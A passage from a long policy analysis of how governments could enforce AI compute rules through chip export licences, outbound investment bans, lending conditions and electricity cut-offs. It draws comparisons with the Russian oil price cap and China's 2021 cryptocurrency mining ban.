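The promise to match capacity could therefore work as a security deposit, but only if the American data centres are built about as quickly as the Emirati ones. The White House's description of the deal gives no timetable. In its July rule, the bureau values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, which probably includes money the UAE has promised but not yet spent.

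The UAE could also threaten to buy chips elsewhere, most obviously from China, its largest trading partner. That threat is probably weak for now. Chinese companies are trying to buy millions of American chips, which suggests that Chinese chipmakers have few good ones to spare. The threat would become more credible if Chinese production caught up.

### Control abroad or dependence on a host

The Commerce Department argues that the sales promote American dominance in AI, and *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) places them in a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy". The UAE agreement arguably extends American control. The UAE has its own export controls, and an American export control officer works there with the local authorities. Washington also chooses who can receive chips without a licence. It had none of this leverage over Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia.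 If the United States had refused to sell, the UAE would have had more reason to build with Chinese technology, free of American conditions.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries hosting AI data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, where officials can get a court order without asking another government. Every large site built in Abu Dhabi reduces that share. Companies have a commercial reason to build there because the average project takes about 22 months from approval to operation, compared with 24 in the United States. That estimate excludes delays from the war with Iran, which has also shown that Gulf data centres may be within missile range.

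Critics also doubt that Washington would punish a violation. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. MGX later used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the July rule and its risks to national security. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

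Even without those business ties, the decision would be difficult. Suppose the bureau learned in March 2027 that G42 was renting 50,000 chips to a Chinese company without a licence. It could let G42's approval lapse in April or withdraw it sooner, presumably without public consultation, since it issued the July rule that way. But officials would have to weigh the violation against a military alliance, promised investment and the interests of American companies in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department took seventeen months to blacklist Megaspeed after inspecting it, even though no military alliance was at stake.

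## Investment bans and lending conditions as limits on AI

AI companies and data centres need money as well as chips, and a government can control some of that money even when the company or data centre is abroad. Since January 2025, the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies, partly based on how much compute a company used to train its models. The restriction applies to the investors, so American officials can enforce it at home, but Chinese developers can look for money elsewhere.

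### Who may not invest, and in what

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) binds American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American company must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign company it controls from making a banned investment. An American director of a foreign fund may not approve such an investment, but can comply by staying out of the decision.

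The rule restricts investment in companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology and are headquartered, registered or mainly do business in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. It also covers companies elsewhere if Chinese people or companies own at least half of them. Americans cannot avoid the rule by buying convertible debt instead of shares, or by forming a joint venture with a Chinese company outside China.

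The investment rules cover a loan only if it gives the lender rights like an owner's, such as a share of the profits or a seat on the board, so they exclude ordinary bank loans. A bank may accept a Chinese AI company's shares as collateral, but seizing those shares after a default can count as an investment.

Americans may still buy publicly traded shares unless another law forbids it. This is a large exception, because it includes shares of Alibaba and Tencent, which both develop advanced models. The government reasons that American investors often bring more than money. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) refers to "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed. A venture capitalist who introduces a start-up to engineers and customers provides such benefits, but someone who buys a few Alibaba shares on an exchange does not.

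### Training compute and the investor's questions

Americans must notify the Treasury when they invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The investment is illegal above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^24 if the training data consist mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. The rule also bans investment in developers of military or mass-surveillance systems of any size, and requires notification for some systems meant for cybersecurity or for controlling robots. A deal that would otherwise only need notification is illegal if the Chinese company is on the Entity List.

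At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a company with 10,000 H100s would pass the notification threshold in about seven hours. The ban's threshold is the same as the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but the American rule places duties only on the developer's American investors, not on the developer.

Suppose an American fund wants to buy 10% of a Hangzhou start-up that says it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the fund may invest if it notifies the Treasury. If the start-up really used 30 trillion tokens, the total is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP and the investment is illegal. The fund, like the AI Office, largely depends on the developer to tell it how much data was used.

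The fund breaks the rule only if it knew the relevant facts or had reason to know them. The Treasury therefore looks at whether the fund made "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", including what it asked the start-up, what written assurances it sought, which databases it checked and whether it ignored evasive answers. This is a little more forgiving than the November 2026 rule on chips. The Treasury treats a start-up's refusal to answer as a warning sign, but does not automatically presume that the fund knew the facts.

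The fund can notify the Treasury up to 30 days after the deal, so officials may learn of it only after the start-up has the money. They can force the fund to give up an illegal stake, but if the fund sells its shares to another investor, the start-up keeps the original investment. The rule also appears to allow an investment in a company that has trained only small models, even if the company trains one above 10^25 FLOP the following year. Facts discovered later matter only if they were already true when the deal closed.

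The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the investment or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) gives the fixed sum as $377,700, adjusted for inflation. An investor who wilfully breaks the rule can also face up to 20 years in prison.

### A new law and a ban without thresholds

The programme began under an executive order from August 2023, which a later president could have revoked. In December 2025 Congress wrote it into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which expires after seven years unless Congress renews it. The Act extends the programme to supercomputing and hypersonic systems. The programme previously covered only China, and the Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls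 these additions largely symbolic because American sanctions already block most investment in those countries.

The COINS Act probably matters more for enforcement. It requires the Treasury to search systematically for unreported deals and to let investors ask in confidence whether a deal would be illegal. It also authorises $150 million a year for two years. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) compares this with about $45 million in fiscal year 2025 for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States.

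The Treasury proposed rules to implement the Act on 22 October 2026, and they would abolish the compute thresholds. Americans could no longer make a covered investment in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). The proposal calls such systems "super intelligence", a term that an executive order of September 2026 requires agencies to use, but it covers ordinary ones. A maker of AI-enabled factory robots would count as a developer, as would a company that builds a product on somebody else's model if it "enhances or extends the capability" of that model.

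The Treasury explains that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". This is a serious objection to using training compute alone, and it applies to safety rules too. The flat ban would be easier to follow, since the fund in the example would no longer need to know how many tokens the start-up had used. But a Chinese developer would gain nothing by keeping its models small. The Treasury would also lose some information, because no AI investments would remain legal but require notification.

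WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) adds that the proposal would ban investments in companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies that would otherwise only require notification. The Commerce Department has licensed advanced chips for four companies on that list. Listed shares would remain exempt, so the new ban would mainly affect private and venture deals, as National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) describes a new exemption for underwriters that temporarily hold a company's shares while taking it public, so an American bank could help list a Chinese AI company that an American venture fund could not have invested in a year earlier.

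The proposal also leaves out criminal penalties, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the statute requires final rules by 13 March 2027. Until those take effect, the thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP still apply.

### One fine and about a hundred notifications

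The U.S. Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months and says it has also been watching deals that investors did not report. Its first penalty was $200,000, for an investor who failed to report an AI investment of about $92,000, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026). The penalty was more than twice the investment, so the Treasury must have relied on the fixed maximum rather than the limit of twice the deal's value. This should persuade fund managers to report even tiny deals.

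The penalty is weak evidence that the programme limits Chinese AI, though, because it was for missing paperwork and the investor was under US jurisdiction. The notifications also don't show how many investors dropped deals because of the ban, or whether the Chinese companies then found the money elsewhere.

It can be hard to decide whether a company is covered. In 2025 the Treasury questioned Benchmark Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, about a $75 million investment in Manus, whose AI agent browses the web and writes reports for users. Mondaq's *Treasury's Latest Moves* (2025) describes two points in dispute. One was whether Manus developed its own models or built a product on other companies' models. The other was whether Manus was Chinese, since its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands and had staff in China, Japan, Singapore and the United States. The October 2026 proposal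 would largely settle the first point, because building such an agent on another company's model would count as development.

### China's reversal of the Manus sale

The Chinese government later intervened in the same company for nearly the opposite reason. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it at the end of December for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the purchase in January 2026 and barred two of the founders from leaving the country in March. In April, China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to cancel the deal, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

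By then the sale had closed and Meta had built some of the technology into its own products. Someone briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that such a deal was hard to undo and that the order was mainly a warning to others. The companies still complied. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported in June that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). It also told certain users that it would delete data they had generated since 29 December, the date of the purchase (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

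China achieved this although the buyer was American and Manus had its headquarters in Singapore. The exit ban on the founders was probably important, and Meta also earns a lot from Chinese companies that advertise abroad. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore had held Alice Huang's passport for eight months, but its police then needed evidence of an offence, whereas the Chinese authorities only had to object to the investment. But China could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned from several months of working with the technology.

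The two governments' restrictions leave Chinese-founded start-ups with few ways to take American investment or sell to American buyers. The American rule discourages minority investments like Benchmark's, but exempts a purchase that buys out all the Chinese owners if the company is no longer Chinese afterwards. Meta's purchase might well have qualified for this exemption, but China reversed it.

### How a refused licence reaches a lender

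Banks can make ordinary loans without breaking the investment rule, but they may still lose money when a borrower needs an export licence. Data centre builders often borrow against their chips and the rent they expect from tenants. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that the November 2026 rule on remote access can delay a project, reduce its revenue and lower the value of the collateral.

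Suppose an operator in Norway buys 10,000 H100s and their servers for $400 million, borrowing $300 million of it at 9% interest. It must repay $50 million of the loan in each of the first three years and then refinance the remaining $150 million. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips earn $175 million a year if all of them are rented, and the site costs $30 million a year to run. The main tenant, the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, rents 7,000 of the chips for $123 million a year.

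Those 7,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 111 million, nine times the threshold, so the operator needs a licence to keep serving this tenant. At the end of the first year, the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses the licence. The tenant could keep 757 chips without one, but it has no use for so few and leaves.

The other tenants pay $53 million a year, which leaves $23 million after running costs. In the second year the operator owes $50 million in principal and $22.5 million in interest on its loan, so it is about $50 million short.

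The lender is still owed $250 million. If the chips and servers securing the loan now sell for 55% of their original price, seizing them would bring in $220 million at most. The export rules also reduce the number of possible buyers, since a Chinese company could not normally buy the chips and a Malaysian or Brazilian one would need a licence. Other operators might be selling at the same time, because everyone with existing Chinese tenants above the threshold faces the same February 2027 deadline.

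**Refinancing.** Suppose the operator's owners cover the shortfall until the end of the third year, when the chips are worth $150 million. With the racks empty, a new bank might lend only 60% of that, or $90 million, and the operator would have to find another $60 million. If the original tenant had been on a long contract, the bank might have lent the full $150 million against the rent.

The operator may avoid all this by finding new tenants quickly. Even at $1.50 an hour, the 7,000 chips would earn $7.7 million a month, so the operator could make its second-year payments if it rented them out within about five months. A refused licence is therefore much more dangerous to a lender when rental compute is plentiful than when it is scarce.

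A lender has the most power before it pays out the money, when it can require the operator to obtain any licence it needs. Katten advises lenders to treat export violations as a default by the borrower, and to consider disclosing the rule to investors who buy bonds backed by data centres. Dechert recommends that lenders have a right to information whenever a site's customers, owners or uses change. The lender could also require that no more than 30% of the rent come from tenants who need a licence. In the example, the operator could then lose all those tenants and still make its payments.

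But a lender wants repayment, and a tenant that secretly breaks the rules pays the same rent as any other. A lender that declares a default may also be left with chips worth less than the debt. Similarly, a bank could require tenants to test their models for safety, but it would have little reason to check that they did unless a violation might lead to a fine or a shutdown that threatened the loan. And some lenders are beyond American control, such as the Alibaba subsidiary that reportedly financed Speedmatrix's data centre business in Malaysia.

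### Who pays for data centres

Investors and lenders can influence only the companies that need their money. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that the world would spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028. It expected the largest cloud companies to pay about $1.4 trillion of this, or 48%, out of their own cash, and debt to supply about $1.15 trillion, or 40%. The other $350 billion would come from sources such as private equity and state funds, for which the bank gave no separate figures. The share of debt has probably grown since, because the cloud companies began issuing far more bonds in late 2025.

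These figures suggest that lenders could affect much of the construction, but not that they could stop it. If a bank attached unwelcome conditions to a loan for one of Google's data centres, Google could pay for the building with its own money. A smaller cloud company that buys its chips on credit would have to accept the conditions or find another lender.

An investment ban has the same limitation. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek before its models became famous in January 2025, so a ban on American venture capital had almost no funding to block.

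State-backed projects are probably the hardest to restrict through finance, because a government that wants a data centre for strategic reasons can replace a lender that withdraws and accept losses that a private investor would not. China set up its third state fund for the chip industry in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Capital can even help a government get chips, as the Gulf states' investment pledges to the United States show. Rich companies and governments cannot replace chip suppliers as easily as lenders, so chips are a stronger enforcement point than capital for the largest projects.

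### The price cap on Russian oil

Western governments have tried to enforce a rule through private finance and insurance on a much larger scale. In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from shipping, insuring or financing Russian crude oil bound for other countries unless the buyer paid $60 a barrel or less. They wanted Russia to keep exporting oil, so that world prices would not jump, but to earn less from it. India and China had not agreed to the cap, but the coalition hoped that their importers would need Western services anyway, because a group of 12 insurance associations, mostly based in coalition countries, covered about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

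An insurer does not normally know what a refinery paid for a cargo, so insurers and shipowners could rely on signed declarations that the price was below the cap. Traders who knew the price had to keep records of it. A false declaration could defeat this system, much as a false end-user statement defeats a chip supplier's checks.

The early results looked good. In January 2023 Russia's main export crude, Urals, sold for more than $30 a barrel below Brent, the international benchmark. The US Treasury reported that the Russian government's oil revenue in the first quarter was over 40% lower than a year earlier. It is hard to tell how much of this the cap caused, because the EU stopped importing most Russian crude on the day the cap began. Using customs data, the economists Tania Babina, Oleg Itskhoki and colleagues found in 2023 that oil from Russia's Pacific ports was already selling well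 above the $60 cap. By that July Urals was also selling above $60.

Russia and its trading partners had assembled a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers that operated without Western services. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that these ships carried about 70% of Russia's seaborne oil exports by mid-2024. The United States increasingly imposed sanctions on the ships themselves, including more than 180 in January 2025. The EU and Britain cut the price cap to $47.60 a barrel that September, but the United States kept it at $60.

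A data centre operator would find it harder to get around Western restrictions than Russia did with its shadow fleet of oil tankers. Russia could buy old tankers from owners worldwide, and an old tanker carries oil about as well as a new one. Advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies, and newer chips soon outperform them. An operator that lost its Western lenders could perhaps borrow in China or the Gulf, but it would still need chips that the United States can withhold.

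In other ways the oil cap was easier to enforce. A tanker needs valid insurance for every voyage. An international convention requires tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to be insured against spills, so ports outside the coalition also have a reason to check for cover. No such convention requires data centres to carry insurance, and an operator that has repaid its loan may not need a bank again. The cap also left Russia a legal way to sell its oil. A Chinese developer that is refused a licence has no comparable legal option above the TPP threshold, so it has more reason to look for a covert way around the rule.

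## China's cryptocurrency mining ban and the use of power cuts

Data centres need electricity for as long as they run, and the host state can usually have it cut off because it owns or regulates the grid company. China did this on a large scale in 2021, when it banned cryptocurrency mining. The ban is the best-documented attempt to enforce a rule on large-scale computing by cutting off power. It applied only inside China but affected several other countries.

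Mining is how Bitcoin and some other digital currencies record transactions. Machines guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever solves it first earns new coins. The industry measures computing power as hashrate, the number of guesses per second. An exahash is 10^18 guesses. Electricity is a large part of the cost, so miners go where it is cheap.

### Finding the mines and cutting them off

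China banned cryptocurrency mining partly because of its effects on the coal industry. A participant in high-level government meetings told Fortune (2021) that cryptocurrency mining had increased demand for coal in parts of China, and that some coal producers had reopened idle mines without permission, which led to more fatal accidents. The government also wanted to limit financial speculation.

Inner Mongolia gave the first clear warning in February 2021, when it proposed banning new mining projects, according to Caixin (2021). In May a central government committee on financial stability announced a national crackdown, and several provinces acted within weeks. Miners had expected more leniency in Sichuan because its power came mostly from dams, but official documents described in Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) listed 26 projects that inspectors had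 already visited and set 25 June as the deadline for cutting their power. The province's mines lost power at midnight on 20 June, according to Chinese media reports cited by Hong Kong Free Press (2021).

Officials probably had little trouble finding the large mines. Sichuan had courted the industry for years, and Caixin describes one mine owner who was a frequent guest at government events. A site that draws tens of megawatts also needs an arrangement with a grid company or a power station.

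Small mines were harder to find. That autumn, Jiangsu province traced mining to about 4,500 IP addresses. Forkast reported that the mining used around 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, which Fortune put at 0.01% of the province's electricity demand. This is an average of 10.8 megawatts, slightly more than 10,000 H100s would draw. But each address averaged only 2.4 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. A grid company would struggle to detect that from its meter readings.

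In September 2021 eleven Chinese government bodies issued a joint notice barring power producers, especially small hydropower companies, from supplying mines through the grid or a private line, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). The notice also cut mines off from financial services, raised their electricity prices and prohibited new mines disguised as data centres. Yunnan later announced that it had ended illegal supply to Bitcoin mines from its small and medium-sized hydropower stations, according to Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining*.

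Beijing also gave local officials reasons to cooperate. It added the ban on new mines to its assessments of how well local governments save energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). It expelled a former Jiangxi official for offences that included supporting miners and taking bribes, Bloomberg (2021) reported.

Some miners carried on despite the ban. Forkast reported that Tianjin later added a surcharge of 0.5 yuan (7 US cents) per kilowatt-hour for miners on a list it sent to grid companies. The city was in effect charging extra for an activity that was supposed to have ended. The surcharge would cost a one-megawatt mine about $600,000 a year.

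### What the Cambridge estimates show

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of Bitcoin mining until January 2022. China's share had been falling since well before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). The first three columns below are Cambridge estimates. The last comes from Luxor, a mining services company (Philpot, 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*), so it is not strictly comparable.

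| Share of Bitcoin hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The zero for August 2021 is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge got its data from a few mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share out the rewards. The pools located their members by IP address, so a miner in Sichuan who connected through a German server would count as German. Cambridge's figures showed Germany with more than 4% of the world's mining that August, although the researchers knew of no significant mines there.

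China's reported hashrate then jumped from zero to 30 exahashes a second in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that miners could hardly have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. Many probably never stopped, but hid their location during the worst of the crackdown and later became less careful.

The sample has other weaknesses. The pools accounted for only 32% to 38% of global hashrate, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, and most of them had been based in China. The centre has not updated its map since January 2022. It surveyed mining companies in 2024 instead, and 75.4% of the activity they reported was in the United States. But American companies were much more likely to take part and the survey collected no data from China, so the centre's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*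 (2025) warns against relying on that figure and mentions another estimate of the US share, 36%.

Other evidence confirms that the ban had a large immediate effect. Analysts can estimate the whole Bitcoin network's hashrate from how fast it produces new blocks of transactions, without knowing where the machines are. That total fell by 38% in June 2021, a drop that Rauchs (2021) describes in *Geographic shift* as roughly equal to China's share just before the crackdown.

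Electricity use is harder to disguise than an IP address. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) compares electricity use in China's four main mining provinces with use in other provinces, before and after the ban. It estimates that the ban cut consumption in the four provinces by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, or 0.59% of the national total. That is an average of about 6.4 gigawatts, enough to power more than six million H100 chips.

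The ban is still incomplete five years later. Philpot puts China's hashrate at about 115 exahashes a second in the third quarter of 2026. If the machines use 20 joules per trillion hashes, somewhat more than the newest models, they draw about 2.3 gigawatts. Xinjiang closed more mines in December 2025, which took about 13% of the country's capacity offline, according to Philpot's second-quarter update. The ban has made mining in China smaller and less visible, but some local officials or power suppliers must be tolerating mining on this scale.

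### Kazakhstan and the United States

Before the ban, many Chinese miners were already moving their machines with the seasons, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and back to coal-powered Xinjiang in the dry season. Kazakhstan, across the border from Xinjiang, also had cheap coal power, and its hashrate peaked at 27 exahashes a second in October 2021.

Kazakhstan's grid could not keep up with demand. Repeated power cuts hit the country in late 2021, and the national grid operator, KEGOC, began rationing electricity to mines. It then cut off all mines for the last week of January 2022, including legal mines registered with the government. A blackout still hit Kazakhstan and two of its neighbours a day after the cut-off began, so mining was not the grid's only problem. In March the authorities announced that they had closed 106 illegal mines. The government also raised taxes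 on mining, and by the third quarter of 2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the world's ten largest mining countries for the first time in years.

Kazakhstan's reasons were very different from China's, since it needed the electricity for homes and factories. But authorities in both countries could stop the large mines within days, without having to prove in court what any particular machine was doing.

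Other machines went to the United States. George and colleagues found that Chinese exports of mining equipment there rose after the ban, mainly to states with existing mines, such as Texas and Georgia. Commercial and industrial electricity use rose in those states, and old coal-fired power stations supplied most of the extra power. The researchers estimate that the American increase cancelled out 31% to 37% of the reduction in China. Their estimate covers only China and the United States, so it leaves out machines that went to Kazakhstan or Russia.

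Global hashrate had almost fully recovered by December 2021. Beijing could still achieve its main aims, which were to save coal and reduce financial risk at home, even if mining moved abroad. Relocation would be a much bigger problem for an AI safety rule. If a government closed a data centre to stop a dangerous training run, and the developer finished the run in another country, the resulting model could harm people in both countries.

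### Are AI data centres easier to control?

An AI data centre would be much harder to move than a cryptocurrency mine. Frances, in *Bitcoin News Today*, cites estimates by the investment firm CoinShares that mining infrastructure costs $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt, compared with $8 million to $15 million for AI. A 100-megawatt AI site would therefore cost $800 million to $1.5 billion, excluding chips. At the $40,000 per H100 assumed for Megaspeed, the 100,000 chips and their servers would add $4 billion. The owner could fly the chips out but would have to leave behind the building, cooling system and grid connection.

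AI data centres are also harder to hide than mining operations. A mining machine works on its own in a basic building and needs only a slow internet connection, so miners in Jiangsu could spread 10.8 megawatts over thousands of addresses. Training a large model that way would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly over fast links. An AI data centre also needs more cooling and greater reliability, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. Running a finished model is easier to split among small sites than training one.

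The miners who left China had to ship their machines and find somewhere to plug them in, but an AI developer can move its work without moving any hardware. If Malaysia disconnected a data centre, the developer could copy its data to Norway and rent chips there, provided enough were available. George and colleagues make a similar point about cloud companies, which can send work to facilities in other countries.

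A power cut also affects everyone in the building. If a tenant used 10 megawatts of a 100-megawatt data centre in Johor for an illegal training run, and the other tenants were banks, hospitals and an airline, cutting the building's power would stop the run but also 90 megawatts of lawful work. By contrast, when China disconnected a Bitcoin mine, the losses fell mainly on its owners and investors, and miners elsewhere kept the currency working.

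In 2022 Shanghai's economic authorities used a more precise method for data centres with many customers. They told operators to check their own sites, stop any customer who was mining, and sign a pledge not to take part in mining. An operator that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on its public credit record. The city used the threat of higher prices to make operators police their customers, much as the United States uses the threat of withholding chips in its rule on remote access.

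The greatest obstacle may be political. Governments now compete for AI data centres, and China discounts electricity for some that use Chinese chips. Sichuan once courted miners too, so official support can disappear quickly when a central government changes policy. But a government is unlikely to disconnect a project that it owns or considers strategic. In Venezuela, estimated hashrate rose by about 20% in the quarter when the government reaffirmed its ban on mining. Philpot attributes the rise to the state, which runs most of the country's mines and enforces the ban against private ones.

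### Who can switch off a data centre in Texas

In most countries a grid operator can cut off large customers in an emergency. Texas wrote such a power into law specifically for data centres and other large users in Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. He signed it after the state's grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests to connect far more new demand than the grid could supply.

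The law applies to sites that request at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when ERCOT orders emergency power cuts. ERCOT can also tell large users with backup generators to switch to those generators or reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. Some critical users are exempt.

The Texas law is meant to keep the grid reliable. If a Texas official used it to shut down a developer that had skipped a safety test, the developer could argue in court that the official lacked the authority, and would probably win. State lawmakers could pass another law that let officials use the same switches to enforce safety rules, although Texas has been eager to attract data centres. A foreign government could only ask Texas or Washington to act.

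The Texas law's threshold of 75 megawatts is also high for this purpose. That much power can run about 75,000 H100s, which at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four days. The developer with 10,000 H100s and a sixty-day training run would need only 10 megawatts, so the law would not cover a site used by that developer alone.

### Data centres with their own power stations

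Many developers no longer want to wait for a grid connection. Elon Musk's company xAI started its first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with the help of portable gas turbines beside the building. A grid company cannot cut off power to a site that generates all its own electricity, and may not have a record of how much the site uses.

On-site power weakens the Texas law in particular, because data centres can comply by switching to backup generators. The switch solves ERCOT's problem, since the data centre stops drawing power from the grid, but it would not help a regulator stop a training run, because the chips would keep working.

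Backup generators can keep a data centre running during a power cut only while they have fuel. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the site would need about 600,000 litres a day, delivered by about 20 tanker lorries that police could stop at the gate.

A permanent gas plant normally gets its fuel from a pipeline, so to cut off the fuel, the government would have to order the gas company to close a valve. Solar panels with batteries have no such supplier, but a site that relied on them alone would need a lot of land. China's September 2021 notice dealt with on-site power by forbidding the generators to supply miners. This rule worked less well against the smallest sites, and Cambridge's researchers list off-grid electricity among the main ways miners stayed hidden. An AI developer would have trouble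 hiding a gas plant, but the host state would need legal authority over the fuel or the generators as well as the grid.

### What an outside country could withhold

A foreign government cannot cut off another country's electricity directly, but it might refuse to supply the equipment or fuel needed to provide it. The American and European rules on AI do not do this, and nobody prominent seems to advocate withholding turbines or transformers to enforce them. Proposals for enforcing AI rules abroad have concentrated on chips.

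**Gas turbines** come closest to chips in how few companies make them. In 2025, GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan were supplying turbines for about two-thirds of the gas-fired capacity under construction worldwide, according to Global Energy Monitor. Buyers without a reservation faced waits of up to seven years. GE Vernova ended 2025 with roughly 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, about four years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026.

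The largest turbines generate more than 400 megawatts each, so the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would need about a dozen if it ran entirely on gas. The American, German and Japanese governments could delay such a project by years if they all refused to supply the turbines, but a refusal by only one would mostly send the order to companies in the other two countries.

But withholding turbines is a poor way to punish a particular violation. Withholding one today would affect electricity that the host state expected around 2030. The state could also give its available power to the data centre and leave other customers short. The buyer could use smaller turbines, piston engines or coal instead. China is the main producer of solar panels and batteries, so a Western embargo might push the host state towards Chinese suppliers.

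Export restrictions on turbines have failed before. Siemens sold four large gas turbines for a power station in southern Russia, on the condition that they stay there. In 2017 the company announced that all four had gone to Crimea, where EU sanctions prohibited it from supplying them. The EU imposed sanctions on several people and companies involved, but the turbines went into service. Since even machines weighing hundreds of tonnes can be diverted, the size of a server rack will not be enough to prevent its diversion.

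A large data centre needs transformers to reduce high-voltage electricity to a level its equipment can use. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated an average wait of 128 weeks for large power transformers, or about two and a half years. An embargo would therefore hurt at first. But many more companies make transformers than make large gas turbines, including several in China and South Korea, so the host state could probably find another supplier.

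Withholding fuel works faster than withholding equipment, because it affects power stations that are already running. Singapore generates about 95% of its electricity from natural gas and imports all of it. Cutting off the gas to stop one data centre would threaten the electricity supply of six million people, which would be far out of proportion to almost any AI violation. Withholding fuel would give no such leverage over Saudi Arabia, which has its own oil and gas.

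Wartime damage to a country's power supply can stop computing there. After American and Israeli forces struck military and energy infrastructure in Iran in February 2026, Iran's estimated hashrate fell from about 9 exahashes a second to 2, according to Philpot. The mines lost power because the damaged grid had to ration it; they were not the reason for the strikes.

The United States requires a formal agreement before it exports reactors or nuclear fuel. Its 2009 agreement with the UAE, for example, bars the Emirates from enriching uranium. The UAE's four reactors now supply about a quarter of its electricity. In principle, a future agreement could include conditions on AI data centres, but enforcing them by withholding fuel would be slow because a reactor can run for about eighteen months between refuellings. It could also be unwise, since the United States uses these agreements to prevent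 the spread of nuclear weapons, and a dispute over an AI data centre might put that at risk.

A development bank or export credit agency could lend money for a power station on the condition that any data centre it supplies follows certain AI rules. This would matter most in poorer countries that cannot borrow cheaply elsewhere. But the lender, like a data centre's bank, would lose most of its leverage once it had paid out the money. It would also be further removed from any violation than that bank, because its borrower, the power company, may not know what the data centre's chips are computing.

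## Finding and checking AI data centres by their power use

Officials can't cut off a data centre's electricity or stop its next shipment of chips unless they know it exists. To stop only some kinds of work, they also need to know what the chips are doing. Power use can help with both, because computing on this scale takes a lot of electricity, and nearly all of it ends up as heat that the building has to get rid of. Outsiders can look for unknown data centres by satellite, but checking the work inside a known one takes a meter and its operators' cooperation.

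### What a satellite image shows

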